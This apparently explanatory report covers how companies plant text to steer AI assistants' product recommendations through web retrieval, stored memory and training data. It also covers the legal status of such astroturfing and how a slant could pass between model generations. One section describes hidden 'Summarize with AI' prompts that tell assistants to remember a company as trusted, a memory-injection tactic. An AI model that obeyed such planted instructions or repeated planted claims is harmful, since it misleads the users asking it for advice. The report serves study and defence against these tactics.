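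Retrieval also explains some cases that involve fraud or error. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and lost its official website. Futurism reports that scammers set up copies of the site and that ChatGPT recommended them to people who asked for the brand's bags. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the search consultant Lily Ray says she asked Perplexity for industry news and got details of a Google update that never happened. Perplexity's two sources were AI-written posts on agency blogs.

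A model can recommend a company that was absent from its training data. The marketing agency Fractl invented a business and added it to simulated search results. When the results included the business, six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

### Instructions stored in memory

Many assistants save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Companies can use this memory to influence answers without changing the model or the web. Microsoft (2026) found that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

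In 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts tried to store a whole paragraph of advertising copy. The free software package CiteMET supplies the code for the buttons, and its promoters describe such tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and says the results varied between assistants and over time. Unlike a preference in the model's weights, a stored instruction affects only the person who clicked, and that person can find and delete it in the assistant's settings.

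### Telling the routes apart

Four checks can show whether a slanted recommendation comes from a web search, a saved memory or the weights.

| Check | If the cause is retrieval | If the cause is stored memory | If the cause is training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch search off | Slant disappears | Slant stays | Slant stays |
| Use a new account with no saved memories | Slant stays | Slant disappears | Slant stays |
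| With search off and no memories, compare models trained before and after the campaign | No slant in either | No slant in either | Slant only in the newer model |
| Remove the promotional pages | Slant fades as search engines drop them | Slant stays until the user deletes the memory | Slant stays until a new model replaces this one |

Suppose a company launches a printer, the Larkdale 200, on 3 February 2025. By the end of April, its agency has published 2,000 buying guides that all mention a fictitious award, the Halden Prize. Model A's training data ends in December 2024 and model B's in August 2025. The company takes the guides down on 1 May 2026. On each date, a researcher using an account with no saved memories asks 200 times which printer to buy for a small office. The percentages are invented.

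| Date | Model | Search | Guides online | Answers naming the Larkdale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | A | On | Not yet | 0% |
| 20 May 2025 | A | On | Yes | 40% |
| 20 May 2025 | A | Off | Yes | 0% |
| 20 February 2026 | B | On | Yes | 43% |
| 20 February 2026 | B | Off | Yes | 6% |
| 20 June 2026 | B | On | No | 8% |
| 20 June 2026 | B | Off | No | 6% |

Model A can't have learned about the printer in training and never names it with search off, so its 40% comes from retrieval. Model B names the printer in 6% of answers with search off, so it must have learned the name in training. Its 43% drops to 8% without the guides, so most of that figure still comes from retrieval.

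The agency might not have caused the 6%, since real customers may have written about the printer too. The researcher could therefore check how often model B names similar printers that came out in the same month without a campaign. If the average is 2%, the campaign could account for the other 4 points. With 200 answers for each figure, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the result would be suggestive at best. The Halden Prize is stronger evidence, because if model B brings it up with search off, the model almost certainly learned it from the guides or from text that copied them.

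These checks are harder to run on real assistants. An app may not let users switch search off completely, though a programmer can often call the model without its search tool. In a second study that ConsumerAffairs describes, asking the same shopping question twice changed roughly half of the recommended brands on several major platforms, so comparing one answer from before a campaign with one from after can't show whether the campaign had an effect. Removing a campaign's pages is also an imperfect test, because copies may remain elsewhere. When fixed pairs of accounts in the Chinese network copied each other's headlines across platforms, the median delay was 32 minutes.

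What a model learned in training can also affect what it looks up. The search marketer Suganthan Mohanadasan (2026) read 60 conversations for *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches* and found that ChatGPT can put brand names into its search queries before it opens any page. A brand the model learned about in training could then appear in the results because the model searched for it, and the answer would cite live web pages and seem to rely only on retrieval. This is one marketer's reading of a small sample, but researchers could check it by recording the queries as well as the citations.

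### Has a campaign changed a model's weights?

No documented case shows that a commercial campaign has changed what a model learned in training. Germain, Burke, and Liu and colleagues all saw effects too soon for training to explain them, and Liu and colleagues explicitly excluded training data from their study. Tang and colleagues tested assistants that could search the web. In their first set of questions, answers named the network's client 59% of the time when a cited page named it, and 15% of the time when none did. That 15% may partly reflect what the models had learned in training, but it could also come from pages that an assistant read without citing. Some of the clients also have independent coverage, so a model could have learned their names from that instead of from the network.

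It is still plausible that some campaigns have affected what models learn. OpenAI's shared crawls could carry text written for retrieval into a training corpus, even if the agency never thought about training. Long campaigns are also more likely to be online when a crawler visits. Among clients with at least 50 articles, the median length of a client's longest campaign was 196 days.

The bicycle campaign may even be large enough to shift a model's preferences. If its articles average 1,000 tokens, they total about 1.2 million tokens. If 14% of those pass a developer's filters, the rough figure used earlier for English web pages, about 170,000 tokens remain. That is within the range that shifted preferences in Graf and colleagues' small base models. But the texts in that study compared two named brands directly, and the doubts about fine-tuning and corpus size apply here too.

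Some marketers seem to be trying to change what models learn. Liao Chenxi, a marketing professor quoted by CUHK Business School, describes writing synthetic content "so that GenAI learns and reproduces desired associations" between shoppers' questions and products as a powerful generative engine optimization (GEO) strategy. Her examples are covert top-ten articles and questions planted on forums. But marketers often use "learn" loosely, and the same articles would also work if models only looked them up.

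Paying to influence retrieval makes more commercial sense than paying to influence training, because the results are easier to check. A week after paying for listicles, a client can query an assistant to see whether they worked. To see an effect on training, the client has to wait for the next model, and by then competitors, reviews and the model itself will all have changed. The agency couldn't show that its work had made the difference unless the articles contained something like the Halden Prize.

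The articles seem designed for quick results. In 2026, 51% of listicle titles on the network's main Bilibili accounts included the year. A guide to the best face creams of 2026 looks current in search results but will be out of date by the time a model trained on it is released. More than half of the accounts that joined in 2025 had published no promotions in the 60 days before the researchers checked.

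If training mattered a lot, one might also expect clients with more articles to appear in more answers. Tang and colleagues found no such relationship, but this is only weak evidence against a training effect because they studied just 14 clients and the assistants were also searching the web. The clients' names appeared in 52% of answers overall, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories.

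Researchers could use the "one king and four queens" slogan to test whether the campaign changed what models learn. The slogan appears in the titles of 254 Bilibili articles, and the campaign began in June 2024. Researchers could ask Chinese models trained before and after that date to rank road-bike makers with search off. Models with published weights would suit this best, because anyone can run them without a search tool and measure the probability of the slogan directly. Researchers would first have to check that cyclists weren't using the slogan before the campaign. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

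Germain's hot dogs and Burke's deodorant are less useful for this purpose. News coverage has now described both as hoaxes, so a later model may have learned the names from articles about the experiments.

### How companies and regulators have responded

Most company statements are about search. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* columnist that ChatGPT uses its own search index, outside search technology such as Bing, and licensed data, and that it works to detect and expose low-credibility sources. After a Tom's Guide writer bought from a fake shop, as described in *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results.

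On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Google Search, according to Search Engine Journal. Google's guide for site owners says that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem". A Google spokesperson had earlier told the BBC that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, were "99% spam-free", BGR reports. Even if that figure is right, the remaining 1% could be concentrated in data voids.

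Liu and colleagues ran their tests before Google's clarification, but Tang and colleagues ran theirs afterward, in October 2026. They found that when asked about Chinese products, 3% of the pages Google's AI Overviews cited and 5% of those its AI Mode cited came from the Chinese network or matched its articles. No comparable figures exist from before May, so it is unclear whether the policy has helped. A page that Google demotes in search can stay online, where any developer's training crawler can still collect it.

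Google addressed gaming of its models as well as its search results. Its spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* columnist that Gemini models use "filtering and other quality-assurance methods" to help prevent large-scale gaming, but he gave no details or test results. Microsoft says that Copilot now blocks known patterns of hidden instructions, separates a user's requests from outside content and lets users review saved memories. In several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Liu and colleagues informed all ten platforms of their findings, and ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI were among those that confirmed receipt.

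In March 2026 China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. The Cyberspace Administration of China then began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and in September a bulletin listed malicious GEO marketing as a form of "AI data poisoning". That term includes text that assistants find by searching, so its use doesn't mean officials had found a change in any model's weights.

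The number of Bilibili accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall after the broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its main example. But on the main Bilibili accounts, the share of promotions with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The bicycle brand's campaign kept publishing rankings until the first days of September. After that, 71 of its 80 new articles took other forms, including "corrections" that called rankings and AI answers misleading and then gave what they claimed was the brand's real position.

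## Is mass-publishing promotional text for AI crawlers illegal astroturfing?

Publishing promotional text for AI crawlers is generally legal if the text is true and shows who wrote it. It is usually illegal in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom if the seller invents customers or hides its control of a review site. No court or regulator seems to have decided how the law applies when people see only an AI system's answer and not the planted text.

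Astroturfing means presenting sponsored messages as the independent views of ordinary people. Typically, a shopper reads a fake review and believes it. If a printer company posts the review for an AI crawler instead, shoppers may never read it. They read an assistant's recommendation, which the company did not write and which may not mention any customer. Semafor's *AI is the latest gatekeeper between brands and buyers* (2026) reports that companies already write "ad copy for bots, not people". Consumer law forbids misleading consumers, so a court would have to decide whether a company that writes fake reviews for crawlers has misled the people who ask an assistant for advice.

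### Deception under US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) gives three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
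3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was deceived. It looks at the whole course of dealing, not just a single advertisement. If a seller intended consumers to interpret a claim in a certain way, the FTC presumes that interpretation is reasonable. It also infers that an implied claim is material if evidence shows the seller meant to make it. Obvious exaggeration is usually allowed, and so are honest opinions if consumers understand their source.

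The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) apply these principles to recommendations. An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views of someone other than the advertiser. The advertiser must disclose any connection with the endorser that consumers would not expect, such as payment. Advertising agencies and reputation management companies may also be liable if they create or spread endorsements that they know or should know are deceptive. The Guides only interpret section 5, so the FTC still has to prove a breach of the Act.

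It is doubtful whether an assistant's recommendation can itself be an endorsement. A user may well believe that it reflects the views of someone other than the printer company. But in one of the Guides' examples, a customer buys a bag of dog food and praises it online, and the post is not an endorsement because it can't be attributed to the manufacturer. An assistant's repetition of planted praise is harder to classify, since the company supplied the praise but did not hire the assistant or approve its answer.

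### The 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials

The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials (16 CFR Part 465) took effect on 21 October 2024. It bans specific practices and allows the FTC to seek civil penalties, which the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) puts at up to $53,088 per violation.

The rule defines a consumer review as an opinion of a product, service or business that comes from a consumer or "purported consumer" and appears on a site, or part of a site, that exists to collect and display such evaluations. A fake review in a shop's review section fits this definition even if the seller wrote it for crawlers. Forum posts generally don't fit it, and when the FTC (2024) issued the rule, it gave Reddit as an example of a site whose "free-floating consumer statements" fall outside the definition. It added that a statement might be a testimonial if an advertiser had paid for it.

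A consumer testimonial is a promotional message, published anywhere, that "consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions, beliefs, or experiences of a consumer". The rule prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, has used the product or had the experience described. It also covers agencies, because they sell services.

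If a company posts as an invented customer on a public forum, people who see the post will probably believe it. That should be enough to make it a testimonial, even if few people visit the page. The company's argument is stronger if only crawlers can see the text. The FTC refused to remove the word "published" from its definition of a review, reasoning that an unpublished review does not in itself deceive consumers.

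Some planted text doesn't include a fake customer. In Zhang and colleagues' dialogues, for example, nobody claimed to have used the product. A company that published such text might not be creating a testimonial, in which case the FTC would have to rely on section 5.

Under the rule, a business also must not "materially misrepresent, expressly or by implication" that a site it controls offers independent reviews of a category that includes its own products. "Independent" here means that the opinions do not come from a business that sells any of the reviewed products. The FTC declined to limit this ban to sites whose core service is reviewing, because companies had also set up supposedly independent seals and awarded them to their own products. An invented award like the Halden Prize could therefore break the rule if the printer company secretly ran the awarding body.

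Agency networks may fall outside this ban. Suppose an agency runs dozens of ranking sites and a skincare brand pays to be ranked first. The brand may not control the sites, and the agency does not sell skincare. The FTC could still argue under section 5 that hiding the payment deceives readers, but a first violation of section 5 alone usually carries no civil penalty.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

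The FTC made little visible use of the rule in its first year. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), its main action was to send warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025. The first known cases under the rule followed in spring 2026. In April the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement sold as helping children grow taller. The FTC accused them of having employees post fake reviews, rewarding customers for five-star reviews and using fake social media profiles to praise the product. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of advertising nonexistent local repair businesses and posting five-star reviews for them.

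Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes two more lawsuits, both from October 2026. The FTC accused Digital Forensics Corporation of misleading victims of sexual extortion into paying at least $60 million for help it did not provide. It also alleged that the company paid people, including rideshare drivers, to write fake reviews. This complaint cites both section 5 and the rule.

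The other complaint, against the passport service GovAssist, cites only section 5 for the fake reviews. Legal 500 points out that the rule's fake-review provisions apply only to whoever wrote, created, bought or sold the reviews, and the complaint does not identify those people. The same problem could arise with text planted for crawlers. If investigators found a thousand anonymous posts praising one printer, they would first have to connect the posts to the printer company or its agency.

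All four cases concern reviews for human readers, and none appears to involve AI answers.

The FTC has also withdrawn a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could write fake reviews. The order banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials, and the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cancelled it in full. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the decision on 22 December 2025, the same date that appears on the FTC's template for the warning letters.

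The commissioners found that the original complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had written deceptive marketing material, that anyone had published its users' reviews, or that Rytr knew or should have known of illegal use. In the announcement, the FTC's consumer protection director objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

Fake reviews remain illegal after the decision. The FTC order confirms that a supplier can break the law by giving sellers deceptive marketing material, by selling an inherently deceptive product, or by supplying a customer it knows, or has reason to know, will use the product to deceive. An agency that invents customers for a client therefore faces much greater legal risk than the maker of a general writing tool.

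### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a blacklist, Annex I, of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. For these, a regulator does not have to show that the practice would have changed anyone's purchase. Three entries are relevant to planted text:

- using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for it
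- falsely claiming or implying that one is not acting as a trader, or posing as a consumer
- submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote products, or commissioning someone else to submit them

The third entry prohibits submitting a false review and does not mention who reads the review. The first entry is harder to apply, because it concerns editorial content in the media and depends on whether consumers can identify the payment. A court would have to decide whether an agency's ranking page counts as editorial content. Where no blacklist entry applies, the Directive's test is generally whether the practice is likely to mislead the average consumer and lead to a different decision.

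The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has a similar list of banned practices, in force since April 2025. It bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews, hiding the fact that a reviewer received an incentive, and selling services that do either. A fake review is one that is presented as reflecting a person's genuine experience but does not. It need not appear on a dedicated review site, so a forum post by an invented customer may be a fake review in the UK even where the FTC would have to treat it as a testimonial. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

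China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law prohibits false or misleading commercial publicity, including about user reviews. A revision in force since October 2025 also explicitly prohibits organising fake reviews for other businesses. Separate rules on internet advertising require an "advertisement" label on posts that promote a product through shared experiences or consumer reviews and include a purchase link. A listicle without a purchase link might not need the label, but it could still be false publicity. No published decision seems to apply these laws to text that influenced a model through training.

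### Does misleading the machine mislead the shopper?

The case for liability starts with the company's purpose. A printer company that posts 2,000 fake reviews for crawlers wants language models to tell shoppers that its printers rarely jam, and wants shoppers to buy them for that reason, so the shoppers' false belief is a foreseeable and intended result. Because the FTC considers the whole course of dealing, it could treat the posts and the model's recommendation as one deceptive practice. It could also infer from the company's plans that the claim was material.

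US law already covers some sellers who mislead consumers through intermediaries. For example, a supplier can break the law by giving deceptive marketing material to retailers, who pass the claims on to customers. An assistant that repeats a planted claim is a similar intermediary between the seller and the shopper.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology v Bert Peelaers* (2013). It held that a company was advertising when it put a rival's product names in its website's metatags, which are hidden keywords for search engines. The metatags could influence what consumers bought, even though users could not see them and only the search engine read them directly. The case concerned a search engine rather than a language model, and a different directive, on misleading and comparative advertising. But it is the closest authority for the view that text written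 for a machine can be advertising to consumers.

A seller could argue that it is not liable because it made no statement to the shopper. A retailer who repeats a supplier's slogan passes on the supplier's claim, whereas an assistant writes a new answer from what it has learned or looked up. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. A seller could cite such rulings to argue that the platform alone made the claim. This would not necessarily clear the seller, because two businesses can both be responsible for one deception.

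A seller could also argue that its posts were not likely to mislead anyone. This defence is much stronger against claims about training than against claims about search. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model, so a regulator would struggle to use such a result to show that the posts were likely to change the answers shoppers get. But assistants with web search have repeated false articles within a day. The same campaign might therefore break the law through its effect on search results even if nobody could prove an effect on training.

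Materiality is uncertain too. The FTC presumes that a claim about a product's cost, performance or durability is material, and an assistant might well repeat such a claim. But it might also say only that it would choose HP, which is an opinion and makes no factual claim about the printer. The shopper may still give that opinion weight, believing that no seller influenced it. The FTC would probably need evidence about how users understand such recommendations.

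The FTC has given little sign of how it would decide. When it was writing the 2024 rule, a consumer group asked it to cover fake engagement figures that the public cannot see but that sellers use to gain an advantage in ranking algorithms. The FTC replied that these were outside the scope of the rulemaking, which left open whether the practice is legal. The Rytr decision suggests that the current commissioners would want evidence of actual publication and harm before bringing a new kind of case.

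Section 5 also bans unfair practices, even if they involve no statement to consumers. The FTC would have to show that planted text causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that its benefits do not outweigh the injury. A shopper can hardly avoid influence from text that never appears on the screen, and fake reviews have no obvious benefit. Substantial injury would be harder to prove, because the shopper loses little if the recommended printer is as good as its rival and costs the same.

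The argument for liability seems stronger when a seller plants false claims and an assistant can be shown to repeat them. Regulators may rarely need that argument, because most planted text is on pages that people can also read, and a fake testimonial on such a page can be illegal whether or not it influences an AI system.

### Four test cases

The table applies the rules to four kinds of text. The entries are interpretations, since no regulator seems to have ruled on using any of them to influence a model.

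| Text | United States | EU and UK | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, signed product pages written for crawlers | Legal | Legal | Settled |
| Thousands of posts by invented customers | Breaches the 2024 rule if they are reviews or testimonials | Blacklisted | Settled for posts people can read |
| Comparison site secretly run by the seller | Breaches the 2024 rule if it claims or implies independence | Blacklisted if it hides that a trader is behind it | Settled for sites people can read |
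| False text shown only to crawlers | The rule probably does not apply, but section 5 might | Probably a commercial practice, by analogy with metatags | Undecided |

A printer company may publish thousands of accurate pages under its own name, even if it designs them for crawlers. It needs evidence for factual claims, such as that its printer uses 20% less ink than a rival's. The law allows a boast like "the world's greatest printer" because shoppers do not take it seriously. It is less clear what happens if an AI assistant turns that boast into a serious claim that experts consider the printer the best. The company did not write that claim, but its legal position might be weaker if it worded the boast to produce it.

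The assistant might also leave out who made a claim. US law requires company officers, and sometimes other employees, to disclose their connection when they praise the company's products. The disclosure must be clear "in each medium through which it is received". An employee's disclosure at the top of a forum post should be enough for people who read the forum. It is an open question whether an AI answer that repeats the praise counts as another medium.

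Using a language model to write posts from invented customers doesn't change their legal status, because the posts still falsely claim that the customers exist. If a court counted each post as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for 2,000 posts would be about $106 million. The FTC would first have to prove that the company knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances implied it knew. The company would find this knowledge hard to deny if it had invented 2,000 customers.

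Attacking a rival is legally no safer than promoting your own product. The US rule bans paying for consumer reviews on the condition that they express a particular sentiment, positive or negative. The FTC's Guides don't treat a fake negative review of a competitor as an endorsement, but it can still be deceptive under section 5.

**A comparison site run by the seller** can be illegal if it misleads readers about who produced its rankings, even if the rankings are fair. The FTC cites its 2017 case against trampoline sellers who ran review sites they presented as independent. It brought that case under section 5, but the 2024 rule now covers the same conduct. A disclosure in small print may not help, since the FTC believes that a contradictory disclosure cannot cure an express claim of independence.

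**Text shown only to crawlers.** A website can detect a crawler and send it a different page from the one people see. This is harmless if the crawler's page has the same facts in a simpler layout. If the page contains invented customers, it is good evidence that the seller wanted to influence the machine. But the FTC would have no review or testimonial that a consumer could have read, so it would have to argue that the whole scheme is deceptive or unfair. That makes this case the best test of whether misleading a machine is enough to break the law.

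### Lawsuits by competitors

A company that loses sales to a rival's planted text may be able to sue without waiting for a regulator. In the US, section 43(a) of the Lanham Act allows lawsuits over false statements about goods in commercial advertising or promotion, whether they praise the advertiser's own products or attack someone else's.

In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court required the plaintiff's injury to result directly from the deception, usually because misled customers take their business elsewhere. Epson would have to show that planted text led assistants to make false claims and that it lost sales or reputation as a result. That is harder than showing that a practice is likely to mislead, as the FTC must. Even tracing an answer to its source would be difficult, because the developer holds most of the relevant training data and search records.

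Many US courts also ask whether the seller spread the statement widely enough among potential buyers for it to count as advertising. Thousands of forum posts that hardly anyone reads may fail this test, unless the court also counts people who get the claim from an AI assistant.

An older case gives some support for considering text that people don't see. In *Brookfield v. West Coast* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a video rental chain could infringe a rival's trademark by using it in hidden metatags, because this could draw the rival's customers to the chain's site. Later US courts have been more sceptical of metatag claims. *Brookfield* was also about trademarks, so it does not establish that hidden praise for a product is false advertising.

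### Political persuasion

Consumer law mostly does not apply to text that promotes a political party, a policy or a government. The FTC (2016) limited its policy on disguised advertising to commercial speech, and its 2024 rule applies mainly to businesses. The EU and UK rules cover traders who promote products to consumers. None of these would normally cover a group that planted 10,000 articles praising a tax reform, even if it invented the authors.

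Other laws may require disclosure. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires political adverts to carry labels identifying their sponsors. In the US, the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires registered agents of foreign governments to label material they distribute on those governments' behalf. Neither law was designed for text that reaches people through a language model. A US ban on political text written for crawlers would face a serious First Amendment challenge, because political speech has much stronger protection than commercial advertising.

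The line between advertising and political speech is less clear when a company argues for a policy that would help it sell products. If a printer maker plants articles against a law on refillable ink cartridges, it is taking part in a political debate. If the articles also claim that refilled cartridges damage printers, a regulator might treat that claim as advertising for the company's own ink.

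## Can a steered opinion pass from one model to the next?

A steered opinion could pass from one model to the next, but nobody seems to have tracked a planted product preference through two generations of models. In the closest experiment, models were trained on planted material, including favourable views of a politician, and then wrote text for training other models. That text showed almost no trace of the planted material. However, political slants and simple preferences can pass between models under some conditions.

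A steered opinion can pass from one model to the next in three ways. Someone may ask an assistant which printer to buy and post the answer on a blog, where a later crawl collects it. A developer may train a new model on an older model's answers. Or a developer may use an older model to rewrite or grade the text for the next training run. In any of these ways, a new model could still pick up the printer company's slant even if its developer blocks the company's own pages.

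### A simple recursion

The following calculation is only an illustration, which nobody has fitted to real data. Suppose planted text has raised the share of printer comparisons that favour HP from 50% to 70%, a slant of 20 points. A model trained on this text writes comparisons of its own, and people publish them. Let $g$ be the fraction of the corpus's slant that appears in the model's writing, and $s$ the share of printer text in the next corpus that models wrote. If the planted pages have gone and people write the rest without any slant, then

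$$d_{n+1} = s\,g\,d_n,$$

where $d_n$ is the slant in generation $n$. With $s = 0.4$ and $g = 0.5$, 20 points become 4 and then 0.8. With $s = 0.8$ and $g = 1.5$, they become 24 and then 28.8. The slant grows whenever $s$ times $g$ is above 1, until nearly every comparison favours HP.

But planted pages often stay online. If they add 20 points to every new corpus, the slant in the fading example settles at 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25 points, only 5 of which come from the models' own text.

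The value of $g$ depends partly on how a model picks its words. If 60% of the text favours HP, a model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities recommends HP 60% of the time, so $g$ is 1. A model that always gives the most likely answer recommends HP every time, so a slant of 10 points above an even split becomes 50 and $g$ is 5. Alignment training can lower $g$ by making answers more balanced. If nine in ten answers are balanced, and each counts as half a recommendation for each brand, the 10 points shrink to 1 and $g$ is 0.1.

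To measure $g$, researchers would train a model on text with a known slant and have it write the kind of reviews and comparisons that people publish. They would then count how many favour each brand and subtract the corresponding counts for a clean model. The preference score can't be used to calculate $g$, because it doesn't count what the model writes.

To measure $s$, researchers would take the pages on a subject that pass a developer's filters and estimate how many were written by models that learned the slant. However, a detector that recognises machine writing does not necessarily show which model produced it.

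### How much of the web do models write?

The most thorough estimate of how much of the web contains AI-generated text comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for the programs' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Since January 2025, the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year.

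Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives lower figures for English-language pages. It found strong signs of AI authorship on around 10% of the 10,000 pages it sampled in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). The share was over one-third among pages published since ChatGPT's release, but that figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, and only 10% to 15% of pages had one.

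Graphite, a marketing firm, looked only at new articles. Its sample was 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

| Source | Text counted | Share written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
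| Pew Research Center | English-language pages, July 2026 | around 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Dated pages published since ChatGPT's release | over one-third |
| Graphite | New English-language articles, early 2026 | 49.9% |

Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages is about three times Pew's for nearly the same month, although both teams used the detector Open Pangram. Part of the gap is probably because Visokay and colleagues included text that a model had only edited and adjusted for text that detectors miss, whereas Pew reported the pages its detector flagged. Graphite's share has stayed near half for five quarters while Visokay and colleagues' total has kept rising. These trends are compatible because the total rises as long as new pages contain more machine-written text than old ones.

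None of these figures measures $s$ for printers. Promotional text tends to appear where models write the most. Visokay and colleagues put the share of model-written text at 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites, and at 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected ones. Models might write nearly all the text about an obscure product. But developers also keep pages from older crawls, which lowers $s$ for the corpus as a whole.

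If $s$ is 0.5, close to Graphite's figure, a slant grows only if $g$ is above 2. If $s$ is 0.24, $g$ would have to be above 4. So a slant would usually fade on this route unless models greatly exaggerate it.

### What happens to a slant over many rounds?

Some models exaggerate a slant when they train on their own writing. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 US political news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote 1,518 articles, which were used to train the next model, and so on for ten rounds. A classifier judged each article's political leaning.

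The first model's articles already leaned right 53.7% of the time, even though its training data was balanced. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off. An even split would put a third of the articles on the right, so the slant above that level rose from about 20 points to 34. Models wrote all the training text in these rounds, so $s$ was 1 and $g$ was about 1.09 per round. With the same $g$ and $s$ at 0.4, the slant would shrink by more than half each round.

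Even that $g$ may be higher than it would be in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues had the models write without random sampling. As in the printer example, this can turn a slight leaning into a consistent one. The articles also became repetitive and were largely incoherent by the tenth round, so their political labels may not mean much by then.

Keeping real articles in each round limited the slant when those articles were politically balanced. When Wang and colleagues kept a random 10% of them, the right-leaning share was about 42% after ten rounds. In a second experiment, which started from only centrist articles, keeping 10% real text did not help because that text had the same slant, and the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. By analogy, keeping old web pages would protect a model from a planted preference only if those pages did not contain the planted text.

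*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) studied gender bias over five rounds, using short professional biographies and a 500-million-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The study measured how differently the model recognised men's and women's occupations. After training on human-written biographies, the gap was 13.2 on the study's scale. When each new biography began with 30 tokens of a real one, the gap reached 20.4 in the fourth round. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth as the model's general ability dropped to chance level.

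So $g$ may depend on how people prompt the model, and it can change from round to round. The first round of this experiment is the most worrying for a developer because the gap had already grown by about 3 points in both versions, while the score on a general knowledge test had fallen by less than 2 points and perplexity had improved.

The recursion also leaves out any slant the model may have of its own. GPT-2 produced few left-leaning articles even before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) tracked gender bias through three rounds of text from Google's Gemma-2-2b-it, and the bias apparently settled at the same level regardless of where it started. If brand preferences behaved this way, a planted preference would fade over time, and the models would favour whatever they would have favoured without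 it, perhaps the most familiar brand.

### Model collapse

Repeated training on machine-written text can also damage a model overall, which is called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the two stages that Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. In early collapse, a model loses rare information from its training data. In late collapse, its output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original text.

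Early model collapse tends to remove rare text, so it would hurt a campaign for an obscure brand first. Text promoting a little-known printer is rare, whereas praise for HP has more ordinary text about HP around it.

Researchers disagree about how far collapse threatens real models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) reports that collapse does not occur if developers add machine-written text to the human-written data instead of replacing that data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in a mixture of the two unless the machine-written share shrinks towards zero.

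The two papers partly use different standards. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) notes that some definitions of collapse include any lasting harm from synthetic data, while others require the error to keep growing. When new data is added to old data instead of replacing it, the error stays bounded even as the human-written share falls towards zero. This is closer to how developers use web crawls, so total collapse is unlikely.

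Preventing collapse does not necessarily remove a slant, as the centrist articles showed. Wang and colleagues also found 3,243 of GPT-2's 9,216 output neurons whose weights changed along with its political slant, and 1,033 whose weights changed along with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance if the groups were unrelated. This fits the researchers' view that slant and collapse have different causes.

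### Training on an older model's answers

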